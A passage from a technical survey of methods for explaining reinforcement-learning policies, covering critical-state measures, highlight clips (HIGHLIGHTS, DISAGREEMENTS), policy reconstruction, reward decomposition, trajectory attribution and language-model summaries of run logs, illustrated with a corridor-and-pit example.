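Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, built a method on these measures for people who have to decide whether to use a robot and when to take over from it. They argue that such a person doesn't need to know what the robot would do everywhere, because in most states of most tasks the outcome is similar whatever it does. For their main test, a simulated car that overtakes slower traffic, the method worked as follows:

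1. Train a policy that maximises reward and also acts as randomly as it can.
2. Run the policy for 10,000 time steps.
3. Compute the gap between the best and the average action value in each state, and keep the 10 percent of states with the largest gaps.
4. Group these into ten clusters, using the output of the network's last hidden layer to describe each state.
5. Show the user the most critical state of each cluster and what the policy does there.

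The clusters are needed because critical states occur in runs. When a ball is about to reach the paddle in Pong, the choice of action matters in many frames in a row. The ten states with the largest gaps might then all come from the same moment.

The training in the first step makes the entropy rule possible. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Its entropy is then zero everywhere, so every state is critical under the low-entropy rule, as in the corridor. Huang and colleagues therefore use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds $\alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$ to the reward at each step. The agent then acts more randomly in states where its choice matters less.

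Even so, entropy does not reliably show how much is at stake. Such training favours policies that pick each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. With the action values of the corridor and $\alpha = 0.1$, the entropy is lowest in state 2 (0.95, compared with 1.18 in state 5), so the rule selects the state where the agent could step into the pit. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the entropy is 0.13 in state 2 and 0.08 in state 5, so state 5 looks more critical. In both cases the agent practically never steps into the pit, so the entropy depends on how it divides its choices among the other actions and would barely change if the pit were a thousand times worse.

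Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy in practice, because a policy can get the bonus for randomness without acting randomly. For example, if the environment clips every steering command above 1 to 1, a policy can have high entropy by spreading its probability over many commands above 1, even though the car always steers the same way.

The critical states come from the policy's estimates, so they can reveal what it has failed to learn. In Huang and colleagues' example, a self-driving car's critical states include stopping at an empty crosswalk. One user may decide not to ride in the car because of this. Another may accept it but notice that no critical state shows a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk, and be ready to take over in that situation. Noticing a missing state is much harder than noticing a wrong one, since the user has to guess from ten pictures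 which other states the policy would treat as critical. Huang and colleagues tested with people whether such pictures lead to better-placed trust. They suspect that one shouldn't trust a policy that performs well but has implausible critical states, because it may fail in situations outside its training, but they leave the question open.

### Critical and strategic states in Minipacman

Luss and colleagues repeated the corridor comparison with their two Minipacman policies. Instead of a strategic state, they picked the board from a group with the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions. They estimated each action's value as the immediate reward plus the average value of the next board over the ghost's random moves.

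On both boards chosen for EAT, the policy that collects food, Pacman is right beside something to eat. Luss and colleagues attribute the large gap to the pill, which carries a negative reward under EAT, so eating it is much worse than moving away. On the boards chosen for HUNT, the policy that chases the ghost, Pacman is close to the ghost. On one of these boards, moving left could get Pacman eaten, while moving up or down is safe.

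Luss and colleagues conclude that such states are not good examples of what an agent should aim for. This is true, but it isn't a fault of the measure. A board where one step would be fatal shows a user what to watch for, which a strategic state may not. The comparison consists of four examples that the researchers interpreted themselves, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show which kind of state is more useful to people.

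### When the action values are wrong

The gaps depend on values for actions that the agent rarely or never takes, so a network has little data for learning them. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tests how well a trained value network compares actions. The researchers took several actions an agent might choose in a state, executed each in a copy of the environment, and estimated its chance of success from three continuations. Among 195 pairs of actions with different estimates, the network ranked 57 percent correctly, which is not much better than chance.

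The network ranked pairs more accurately when the gap was larger. It got 53 percent right in the half with the smaller gaps and 71 percent right in the quarter with the largest. Three continuations give only a rough estimate, so some of the network's apparent errors may be due to chance. The result is fairly encouraging for methods that show only the states with the largest gaps, but picking the largest of many noisy gaps also favours states whose gaps are inflated by error.

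Gaps also depend on how the network learns its values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, added a layer that shares values across the actions in a state. Across 57 Atari games, this widened the gaps between actions and greatly reduced how much the networks overestimated values. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore be too high or too low for another, even in the same game.

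### Replacing the agent's actions with random ones

One can avoid learned action values by changing what the agent does and watching the outcome. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment $t$ as the expected loss if the agent takes $n$ random actions in a row and then returns to its policy:

$$c(t,n) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[G_t]$$

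Here $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with its actions at times $t$ to $t+n-1$ replaced by random ones. The loss is estimated by saving the game at time $t$, replaying it many times with different random actions, and averaging the results.

The expected loss from a single random action in the corridor is the gap between the best and the average action, which is 0.485 in state 2 and 0.079 in state 3. With two random actions, the expected loss in state 3 triples to 0.243, because the agent can step left and then down into the pit. A gap computed from single actions can't capture this two-step risk.

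Grushin and colleagues compared true criticality with gaps that are quick to compute. They used the gap between the highest and lowest action values for one type of agent, and between the highest and lowest log probabilities for another. In the shooting game Beamrider, a single random action usually did little harm unless the gap was large, but sixteen random actions in a row usually hurt the agent's performance even when the gap was fairly small. At many moments with large gaps, taking up to four random actions did no harm.

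In Pong, the gap underestimated the importance of some situations, even though the agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21. An agent can therefore play almost perfectly and still have misleading gaps, perhaps because playing well requires only picking the best action, not estimating how bad the others are.

Grushin and colleagues make the quick gaps usable by converting them into safety margins. A safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take with about 95 percent confidence that its expected loss will stay within a limit set by the user. In Beamrider, the 5 percent of moments with the smallest margins contained 47 percent of one agent's losses. Supervising only those moments could perhaps prevent almost half of the losses. This is impressive for such a crude measure, although more than half of the losses occurred at other moments.

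### Replacing the agent's actions with a default

A random action is often a strange thing to do. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, ask instead where the agent's choice is better than a simple default, such as repeating its previous action. Their method borrows from software testing, where engineers look for a bug by comparing which lines of code run in failed and successful tests:

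1. Run the agent many times. When it first meets a state in a run, decide at random whether it will use its own action or the default there, and keep to that decision for the rest of the run.
2. Mark each run as a success or a failure, for example by whether the reward exceeds a set amount.
3. Give each state a score for how strongly the agent's own action goes together with success.
4. Rank the states by their scores.

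They use four formulas for the score. One of them, Tarantula, amounts to

$$\frac{p}{p+f}$$

where $p$ is the share of successful runs through the state in which the agent used its own action there, and $f$ is the same share for failed runs. If the agent used its own action in 75 percent of the successful runs and 25 percent of the failed ones, the score is 0.75. A state where the choice makes no difference scores 0.5. The paper prints the formulas in their debugging form, which gives high scores to whatever goes together with failure, so success and failure have to swap places here.

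The choice of default greatly affects the result. If the default is to repeat the previous action, the agent in the corridor keeps stepping right, so after the first step no state matters, not even the one beside the pit. This default picks out the states where the agent has to change its action. In a small grid world, states where the agent has to turn scored higher than those where it walks straight ahead.

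Pouget and colleagues also tried random actions as the default, with the agent repeating the same random action whenever it returns to a state. In the corridor, a wrong action in any one state would put the agent in the pit or trap it in a loop, so all five states would be equally important for reaching the goal. If success only meant staying out of the pit, only state 2 would matter. Users of this method therefore have to choose both the default and the definition of success carefully.

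To test the ranking, Pouget and colleagues let the agent use its own action only in the top-ranked states and the default action everywhere else, and measured how many states it needed to recover 90 percent of its original performance. The table shows some of the results with "repeat the previous action" as the default.

| Task | States with the agent's own action | Steps with the agent's own action | Steps needed with a random ranking |
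|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 69% |
| Krull | 75% | 35% | 98% |
| Pong | 21% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 54% | 99% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 98% |
| BattleZone | 30% | 84% | 84% |
| Seaquest | 48% | 92% | 91% |
| StarGunner | 40% | 99% | 100% |

In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the default is good enough in more than three quarters of the steps. The scores are a good explanation of where the policy matters because they are highest in the less common steps when the pole is close to falling.

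The results for most Atari games are weaker. In 6 of the 23 games, the agent never recovered 90 percent of its performance. In 13 of the other 17, it still used its own action in more than 80 percent of the steps. The ranking removes many states, but mostly ones the agent rarely visits. The comparison with the random ranking also somewhat favors the four formulas, since Pouget and colleagues take the best result among them at each point.

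Pouget and colleagues also found that a good and a bad CartPole policy agree on 80 percent of the actions in the top tenth of states. They suggest that agents learn to get the most important decisions right first. If so, the top of the ranking shows what any reasonable agent has learned, and a person choosing between two agents would have to look further down the list. They didn't test the ranking on people.

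### Errors that matter only in combination

A robot that checks a lock twice can skip either check without harm, but not both. Each check looks unimportant on its own, so a ranking of single states would put both near the bottom. Levin and Chockler (2023) therefore rank groups of states in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*. They argue that a single state is unlikely to be particularly important in a complex environment.

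The method uses two sets of runs. In the first, the agent uses the default in most states, and the method records the states where the agent used its own action in runs that still succeeded. In the second, the agent uses the default in only a few states, and the method records those states for the runs that failed. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding quantities that vary together, to find groups of states that often appear together in these records. It ranks each group by the reward the agent earns when it uses its own actions only in that group.

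In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, the groups recovered most of the original reward with clearly fewer states than the ranking by Pouget and colleagues. Levin and Chockler infer that some states in Krull have little effect individually but a large effect together. These two games suited the method best. In many others, it beat only one of the two main alternatives, which were Pouget and colleagues' ranking and a simple ranking by how often the agent visits a state. A group of states is also harder to show to a person than a single state, especially if its members come from different parts of a run.

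### Training an adversary to find small mistakes

The gap between the best and the worst action can be large because of an action that a trained agent would hardly ever take. For example, a car on an empty motorway could swerve into the barrier at any moment, so the gap is large everywhere. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* with a measure called SCRIM, which considers only small errors. They study robots that learn by imitating demonstrations.

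They keep the robot's policy fixed and train a second network, the adversary, to add a small disturbance to each action so that the task fails. On a scale from −1 to 1, the disturbance can change each part of the action by at most 0.2 in a hammering task and 0.005 in three others. A critic network learns how likely each action is to end in failure. The score of a state is

$$\Delta Q(s) = \bar{Q}(s, a + \delta(s)) - \bar{Q}(s, a)$$

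where $a$ is the demonstrator's action, $\delta(s)$ is the adversary's disturbance, and a higher $\bar{Q}$ means a worse outcome. By this measure, state 2 in the corridor is critical only if a small disturbance can turn a step to the right into a step down.

In the hammering task, the score is highest just before the robot grasps the hammer, while it lines up its gripper with the handle. A small error here can make the hammer fall, even though nothing seems to be happening. The variance of the action values and the gap between the best and the average value both miss this moment and peak later, when the robot is in contact with objects. Ciftci and colleagues explain that these measures need accurate values for every possible action, while SCRIM needs them only for actions close to the robot's own.

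They tested the score by training new policies, giving more weight to high-scoring states. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.5 to 61.5 percent, though one task, inserting a peg, didn't improve. Weighting states by the gap between the best and the average action gave an average of 46.0 percent, and weighting them by the variance gave 49.2 percent. On a real robot arm, successes out of 25 attempts rose from 14 to 19 for stacking cubes and from 14 to 22 for hanging a roll of tape on a hook.

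This is good evidence that the score finds states where accuracy matters, but only indirect evidence that the score would help a person understand a policy. The critic learns while the adversary disturbs every step, so both terms in the formula include the effect of future disturbances. A state can therefore score low because the adversary would make the task fail later anyway. The method needs many failures to learn from, which is a problem if a failure can break something.

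### High entropy in language-model agents

Some researchers who train language-model agents do the opposite and treat high entropy as the sign of a critical state. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that answer questions by searching the web. They define a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the model repeatedly chooses its action in that state, with no randomness in its later choices. Across 294 states from 70 questions, criticality was close to zero in more than half and above 0.4 in around 10 percent. Choosing a search query or a web page tended to matter more than summarising a page or writing the answer.

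Measuring this for every state takes too many runs, so the entropy of the model's actions serves as a substitute. The more critical states tended to have higher entropy (p = 0.002), with an effect size of 0.42. This means that a randomly chosen critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen uncritical one about 71 percent of the time. Entropy is useful for deciding where to use computing power in training, but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular state is critical.

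High entropy doesn't always mean that the outcome depends on the action, and neither do mixed results. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly declined to call a tool in every run, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. They separate the two sources of variation with the identity

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_a\, Q(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_a\, \mathrm{Var}(z \mid x,a)$$

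where $x$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the model's action and $z$ is the reward. The first term on the right is the variation due to the action, and the second is the variation due to later events. To estimate them, Chen and colleagues sample several actions from the same point and several continuations for each action. In one type of task, the first term was larger for the model's response after a missing tool became available than for its response before that. Training the later response raised accuracy from 14 to 28 percent, while training the earlier one lowered it to 9.5 percent.

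The low-entropy and high-entropy rules are compatible because they measure different things. Huang and colleagues look for states where a mistake would do serious harm, even if the agent never makes it. Shen and colleagues look for states where the agent's own indecision affects the result, so they count only actions that the agent might take. The corridor agent never steps into the pit, so state 2 has zero criticality by Shen and colleagues' definition. Karino's variance and the first term in the identity differ in the same way. Karino's variance weights all four actions equally and is 0.518 in state 2, while the first term weights them by the agent's own probabilities and is zero. Zero is the right value for training, because the agent has nothing left to learn in state 2, but a person who may have to take over there still needs to know about the pit.

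## Showing selected runs

A person can also learn about a policy by watching it act. A run shows the agent's behaviour in order and in context, and nobody has to group or label any states first. But most of a run is usually dull, and a viewer may give up before anything important happens. Amir and Amir (2018) give the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. Their paper, *HIGHLIGHTS*, presents the best-known method for selecting clips. They compare their clips to the videos that sports scouts use to judge players, except that a summary of an agent should also include its failures.

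### Choosing the clips

Strategy summarization is the task of choosing $k$ clips, each with $l$ consecutive steps, that best convey the policy:

$$T = \{t_1, \dots, t_k\}, \qquad t_i = \big((s_i,a_i),\,(s_{i+1},a_{i+1}),\,\dots,\,(s_{i+l-1},a_{i+l-1})\big)$$

The clips come from recorded or simulated runs. The number $k$ reflects the limits on the viewer's time and attention. Amir and Amir use clips instead of single states because one second of a car's driving shows very little.

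Deciding what "best convey" means is the hard part. Amir and colleagues think a good summary should cover the states likely to interest the user, be short, suit the user's purpose and give some idea of how likely each state is. With only five clips, these aims conflict, since every clip of a rare emergency replaces one of normal driving.

They suggest two ways to find interesting states. One uses the agent's values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, and the other uses people's judgment. For the second, researchers would give people an agent that is complete except for its strategy, ask them to program the strategy, and look at which situations their programs treat differently. This would find situations that people consider important even if the agent's values do not identify them as important, but researchers would have to recruit people and analyse their programs for every new task.

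### HIGHLIGHTS

HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays:

1. Run the policy in a simulator and keep a list of the last $l$ steps.
2. Score each new state by its importance, the gap between its best and worst action values.
3. If the summary has fewer than $k$ clips, add the state. Otherwise, add it only if its score is higher than the lowest score in the summary, and drop the clip with that lowest score.
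4. Let the run continue for a few steps, then save the list as the clip for this state.
5. After each addition, ignore new states for a set number of steps so that clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after a set number of runs.

For a version of Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir used 50 games and five clips of 40 steps, each showing 29 steps before the important state and 10 after it. The gap between additions was 50 steps. The method needs very little memory because it stores only the current clips and the last 40 steps.

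The gap can keep important states out of the summary. Suppose a fairly unimportant state enters the summary and a much more important one follows 30 steps later. The algorithm skips the second state, and the first state's clip ends too early to show it. The viewer will see that kind of situation only if it comes up again outside the gap.

The scores also depend on what the agent has learned. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous may rate its actions about equally when a ghost is near, so HIGHLIGHTS may leave out the moments that would reveal this weakness. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may not identify the states that people find important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

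### Avoiding near-identical clips

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state on its own, so it can fill the summary with copies of the same situation. In step 3, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state if the new one is more important. Less important states can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

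The corridor with the pit shows the difference. The agent steps right in every state, and states 1 to 5 have importance 0.066, 1.729, 0.154, 0.171 and 0.190. Let $k = 2$, let each clip have three steps, and let the algorithm wait three steps after each addition before it considers another state. Similarity is the distance in squares between two states. The table lists the states at the centre of the two clips after each run.

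| After run | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 5 |

In the first run, both versions add state 1 because the summary is empty. They then skip states 2 and 3 because of the gap, and add state 4. In the second run, state 2 replaces state 1, and state 5 replaces state 4. Nothing changes in the third run, because the gap rules out state 2 again.

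The versions differ in the fourth run, when the agent walks past the pit again. The plain version compares state 2 with state 5, the least important state in the summary, and replaces state 5 with state 2. The viewer then sees the agent walk past the pit twice and never sees it reach the goal. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares state 2 with the copy of state 2 already in the summary. The two copies are equally important, so it keeps both the clip of the pit and the clip near the goal.

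The diverse version can also keep a less important state only because it came first. If it considered every state, it would begin with states 1 and 2. States 3, 4 and 5 are all closer to state 2 than to state 1, so each would need an importance above 1.729 to enter the summary. State 1, the least important state in the corridor, would never be replaced.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, avoid this dependence on order by selecting the clips after recording the agent. They recorded 10,000 steps of each agent, sorted the states by importance and went down the list, skipping any state too similar to one already in a clip. They set the threshold for similarity at the 3rd percentile of the distances between 1,000 random states. This left no obvious duplicates in the samples they checked.

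They also had to change the importance score. The Atari version of Pacman has nine joystick actions, and some do the same thing in many states. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. They therefore used the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, the measure that fails to flag the pit in the corridor.

Their measure of distance is crude because it compares the raw pixels of the screen. Two screens can differ because Pacman has eaten different pills far away, even when it faces the same choice in both. A better measure would have to account for which differences matter in the game.

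### Signals other than importance

A moment can be worth showing for several reasons, including importance. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) select clips by four kinds of signal because they assume that viewers need to see an agent in more than one kind of situation to learn its strengths and weaknesses.

- **Frequency.** States that the agent visits very often show its routine, and states it rarely visits may show where it lacks experience.
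- **Certainty.** An agent is uncertain in a state if it spreads its choices evenly over the actions. The measure is the entropy of the choices divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (all actions equally often).
- **Local minima and maxima.** A local minimum is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state the agent has moved to from there. A local maximum is the reverse. Minima are meant to show difficult situations and maxima favourable ones.
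- **Sequences.** These are the agent's likeliest paths from a local minimum to a local maximum, shown from beginning to end.

In the original corridor, where the agent steps right with probability 0.9, no state stands out by frequency or certainty. States 1 to 4 all count as local minima, because every move from them either leaves the agent in place or takes it to a state with a higher value. None of them is difficult, so the term "local minimum" can be misleading. State 5 is a local maximum, because the agent has nothing left to earn at the goal. The longest sequence therefore runs from state 1 to state 5, which is a good summary of this policy.

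Like SSX, the search for sequences looks for the most likely path through the agent's transitions, but a sequence shows every step of the path, while SSX shows only selected states. Sequeira and Gervasio choose the end point by multiplying the path's probability by the value of its last state. Their formula calculates the path's probability by adding the probabilities of the steps, when it should multiply them. As printed, it would give a path of ten steps with probability 0.5 each a probability of 5, and it would unfairly favor longer paths.

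Agents trained to play the game Frogger show why selecting runs by one signal may not be enough. A frog has to cross a road and then a river, with at most 100 moves per level. One agent could see cars from much further away than the best agent but did worse. Over 2,000 games it lost 4,326 lives, 70 percent of them by running out of moves. Each wasted move does little harm, so a summary based on importance could easily miss the problem. Clips of the agent's most frequent states are more likely to show it hesitating.

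Another agent received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others. It never died there, but it also never completed a level. Clips of it keeping away from the water would look sensible unless the viewer also saw that it doesn't cross the river.

The user has to decide whether to compute these signals from the agent's training or from its finished policy. Training data can show which situations were hard to learn, but a state may then count as uncertain only because the agent tried many actions there early on. To learn what the agent does now, the user should use runs from after training.

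When an element has more than $k$ candidate clips, Sequeira and Gervasio keep the set with the largest product of the distance between its two most different clips and the distance between its two most similar clips. A set with two identical clips has a product of zero, so they never choose it over a set without duplicates. They also fade each clip in and out, because viewers of fast games couldn't always tell which moment the clip was meant to highlight.

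### Clips from which a learner could recover the policy

None of these signals specifies how a viewer gets from a few examples to the rest of the policy. Policy reconstruction makes that step explicit. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, replace the viewer with a learning algorithm $M$ and look for the $k$ examples from which it recovers the policy best:

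$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat\pi(T,M),\ \pi\big) \quad \text{with } |T| = k$$

Here $\hat\pi(T,M)$ is the policy that the learner infers from the examples $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar this policy is to the agent's policy $\pi$. They use two learners.

An imitation learner predicts the agent's action in a state from its actions in similar states, without modeling a goal. To choose examples for the learner, the algorithm tries adding each possible state-action pair, retrains the learner each time, and keeps the pair that results in the fewest wrong predictions in the other states. It repeats this until it has $k$ examples.

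The other learner tries to infer the agent's reward and then works out how an agent with that reward would act. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Each example rules out some rewards. If the corridor agent steps right beside the pit, for instance, it can't have a reward that makes the pit more attractive than whatever lies to the right. Formally, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the states, and an example in which the agent chooses $a$ over $a'$ requires

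$$w^\top\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')\big) \ge 0$$

where $w$ holds the unknown weights and $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect after taking action $a$. The algorithm picks the runs that together rule out the most rewards.

Both learners would predict the corridor agent correctly after seeing it take a few steps to the right. They would disagree if someone moved the goal to state 1 and retrained the agent. The imitation learner would still expect it to go right, while the reward-inferring learner would expect it to turn around.

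Lage and colleagues tested both learners on a 9 × 9 grid, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs. The imitation learner predicted actions more accurately in Pac-Man and the HIV simulator. The reward-inferring learner did better on the grid, where a simple reward explains the whole policy and the imitation learner lacks important information about where things are.

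Each learner usually did much worse with examples chosen for the other, with two partial exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring learner did about equally well with either set. In the HIV simulator, the imitation learner predicted few actions correctly from one set of examples chosen for the reward-inferring learner, but the policy it learned still had nearly the right value.

Having to choose a learner is a serious weakness of the method, because a summary that is optimal for one kind of viewer can be poor for another, and a designer rarely knows which kind is watching. In a user study, Lage and colleagues found that people reason differently depending on the task. Using the reward-inferring learner also means assuming that the agent acts optimally for some reward built from the given features. This leaves no natural way to represent a plain mistake, which is often what a viewer most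 needs to know about.

The order of the examples may matter too. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes work that borrows "scaffolding" from classroom teaching and shows easy demonstrations before harder ones. The objective above treats the summary as an unordered set, so it can't account for order.

### Where two policies part

A person choosing between two agents mostly needs to know how they differ. Separate summaries can hide this. Two good agents may find the same states important and take the same actions there, so their clips look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere. If the clips show different situations, the viewer can't tell what the other agent would have done. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore create one joint summary of both agents. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, works as follows:

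1. Let one agent, the leader, play. In every state, ask the other agent, the disagreer, what it would do.
2. When the two actions differ, let the disagreer play on alone for $h$ steps and record where it goes.
3. Return to the state where they disagreed and continue with the leader.
4. After a number of runs, swap the agents' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which parts of the environment come up.
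5. Rank the disagreements and show the top $k$, with both agents on the same screen.

In Frogger, Amitai and Amir used five clips of ten steps each and let the disagreer play on for five steps. They excluded clips that overlapped too much or that started or ended in the same state.

Ranking the disagreements is harder than finding them. Two drivers may each be convinced that the other is overtaking on the wrong side, and both end up in the same place a few seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore compare where the agents end up. They rescale each agent's action values to lie between 0 and 1, and take the highest one in a state as that agent's value for the state. The importance of a disagreement is

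$$\big|V(s^{L}_{h}) - V(s^{D}_{h})\big|$$

where $s^L_h$ and $s^D_h$ are the states that the leader and the disagreer reach after $h$ steps, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' values for a state.

Suppose the leader's final state is worth 0.9 to the leader and 0.8 to the disagreer, and the disagreer's final state is worth 0.3 to the leader and 0.4 to the disagreer. The totals are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is the difference, 1. This measure works well when one agent is simply better and both agents assign high values to good outcomes.

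This measure of importance works badly when the agents have different goals. If each agent values its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, the values for each state add up to 1.2, so the importance is zero. The algorithm would rank this disagreement last, although it may be the one that a buyer choosing between a fast car and a cautious car most wants to see. Amitai and Amir use such a buyer to motivate the method. Adding up how much more each agent values its own final state than the other's would give 1.2 (0.6 from each agent) instead of zero, and might suit such comparisons better.

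DISAGREEMENTS needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and agents that choose from a list of actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* points out that earlier methods for summarising behaviour all depend on such a list. Two robots that output exact steering angles would disagree slightly almost everywhere, so the paper uses a measure of how far the agents diverge.

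### What clips leave to the viewer

The events in a clip all happened in the order shown, which is not true of every path through a policy graph. In the corridor, a clip shows the agent walking from state 1 to state 3 before entering room B, which a single arrow between the rooms can't show. A clip also keeps details that grouping states would average away, such as Pacman waiting beside a power pill until a ghost comes close.

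The viewer has to infer the general pattern from the clips. A clip may show Pacman turning away from a ghost, but it doesn't show at what distance Pacman starts to turn, or whether it would still turn with a power pill in reach. A decision tree would show such conditions explicitly, and a policy graph would at least show how often the agent moves between kinds of situations. Five clips don't show these frequencies, and selected moments can give a skewed picture of the agent's overall behavior. Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give too much weight to a single event.

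Most of these methods also choose each clip for one state and include the rest of the clip as context. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) criticises HIGHLIGHTS for this and argues for analysing whole trajectories. This would help with the Frogger agent that runs out of moves, because its mistake is spread over dozens of steps. Amir and Amir also mention scoring whole trajectories as a possible improvement.

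Clips suit agents that people can watch, such as robots and game-playing programs. A video of a personal assistant or an investment program would show very little, and Amir and colleagues expect such agents to need some form of text.

### Adding the agent's reasons

A clip shows what the agent did without giving its reasons. One remedy is reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into parts, one for each kind of reward $c$:

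$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Beside the pit in the corridor, the parts are as follows.

| Action in state 2 | From the goal | From the pit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| stay | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| left | 0.590 | 0 | 0.590 |
| down | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A viewer can see, though not from the clip alone, that the agent prefers stepping right to staying because of the goal, and that the pit counts only against stepping down.

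*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds such numbers to HIGHLIGHTS as bar charts. The charts change with every state and take time to read, so the researchers replaced each clip with a still image of its most important state. The viewer sees the reasons for the agent's action but no longer sees the steps before and after it. In Pacman, they showed the bars only for the action the agent chose, since several joystick actions do the same thing. The viewer can then see which rewards the agent expects from that action but can't compare them with the rewards it expects from other actions.

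The bars describe the agent's decision directly, because the agent chooses its action by adding up the same parts. However, the agent has to learn the parts separately during training, so the bars aren't available for a finished agent that learned only the total. The bars also show the reward the agent expects to collect, and the largest source of that reward can differ from what the designer rewarded most. In Pacman, normal pills earn the smallest reward, but an agent with the standard rewards focuses on them because there are so many.

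Saliency maps can be added to a trained network. Huber and colleagues overlaid them in green on HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. To make each map, they traced the value of the chosen action back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels that contributed most. In the layers that process the image, they followed only the strongest input at each step, which keeps the map from highlighting large parts of the maze.

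To check whether the maps depend on what the network has learned, the researchers replaced its weights with random ones, starting from the output. The maps changed, but they depended too little on the last layers. Those layers turn what the network has detected into action values, so the maps don't distinguish well between actions. A viewer may learn that the agent attends to the area around Pacman, but not why it goes left. In user studies, the reward bars had a clearer benefit than the saliency maps.

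### Which training runs led to a decision

Trajectory attribution also shows people selected runs, but these come from the agent's training data and are meant to show where the agent learned to act as it does. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to agents that learn entirely from recorded runs. Other agents may have produced those runs, as in one of the paper's three test environments, so the runs don't necessarily show the policy being explained.

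The method uses a sequence model to turn each training run into a list of numbers, groups similar runs, and trains a new agent with each group left out in turn. To explain a decision, it selects the group whose removal changes the agent's action the most. If several groups tie, it picks the one whose removal changes the training data least. In the submarine game Seaquest, the method split 717 runs into short pieces and formed eight groups. Across the three environments, the groups include behaviours such as falling into lava or refilling oxygen.

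As described, the method always names a group, even if none of the new agents changes its action. In that case, removing the runs made no difference to the decision, and a careful user would want to know that instead. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long run can contain several behaviours, so they attribute decisions to shorter segments that each contain one. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends attribution to agents that collect their own data as they learn. For these agents, removing an early experience could also change which experiences come later.

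## Describing many runs in words

A written summary gives the general pattern, such as "the agent picks up the key, then heads for the door", which a viewer would otherwise have to infer from clips. It can also draw on far more runs than anyone would watch. Earlier methods filled in templates that researchers had to write for each task. A large language model can now write the summary directly from the logs of many runs.

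### From logs to a summary

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, describe a method of this kind called SySLLM. It works as follows:

1. Run the policy for a number of episodes.
2. Turn every observation and every action into a short text, called a caption.
3. Store the captions in order, together with the episode number and the reward so far.
4. Put the stored text into a prompt with general instructions, a description of the task and the required form of the answer.
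5. If the text is too long for the language model, split it into pieces that fit, summarize each piece, and then summarize the summaries.
6. Generate several candidate summaries and choose one.

The captions come from hand-written rules. In MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, the captions list the objects in view and their positions, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left. In Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, they also cover the agent's inventory, its health, nearby threats and the achievements it has unlocked.

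Captions group states much as Abel's function $\phi$ does, because the language model can't tell apart two states with the same caption. If the captions for the corridor named only the room, states 1, 2 and 3 would have the same caption. The summary could then show that the agent leaves room A after about three steps, but not that it always leaves from the same place.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), the first version of this work, includes the prompt for one MiniGrid task, in which the agent has to unlock a door. The prompt instructs the language model to identify recurring patterns and differences between episodes, and to estimate how far the agent can see. It also gives the model the agent's goal, the possible actions and the limit of 70 steps per episode before the model reads any runs.

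The first version put all 50 episodes of an agent into one prompt. The 2026 version adds Crafter, where a single episode can be too long for one prompt and so needs the splitting in step 5. Each piece also goes through step 6. With five pieces and ten candidates each time, the language model writes 50 summaries of the pieces and 10 candidates for the final summary.

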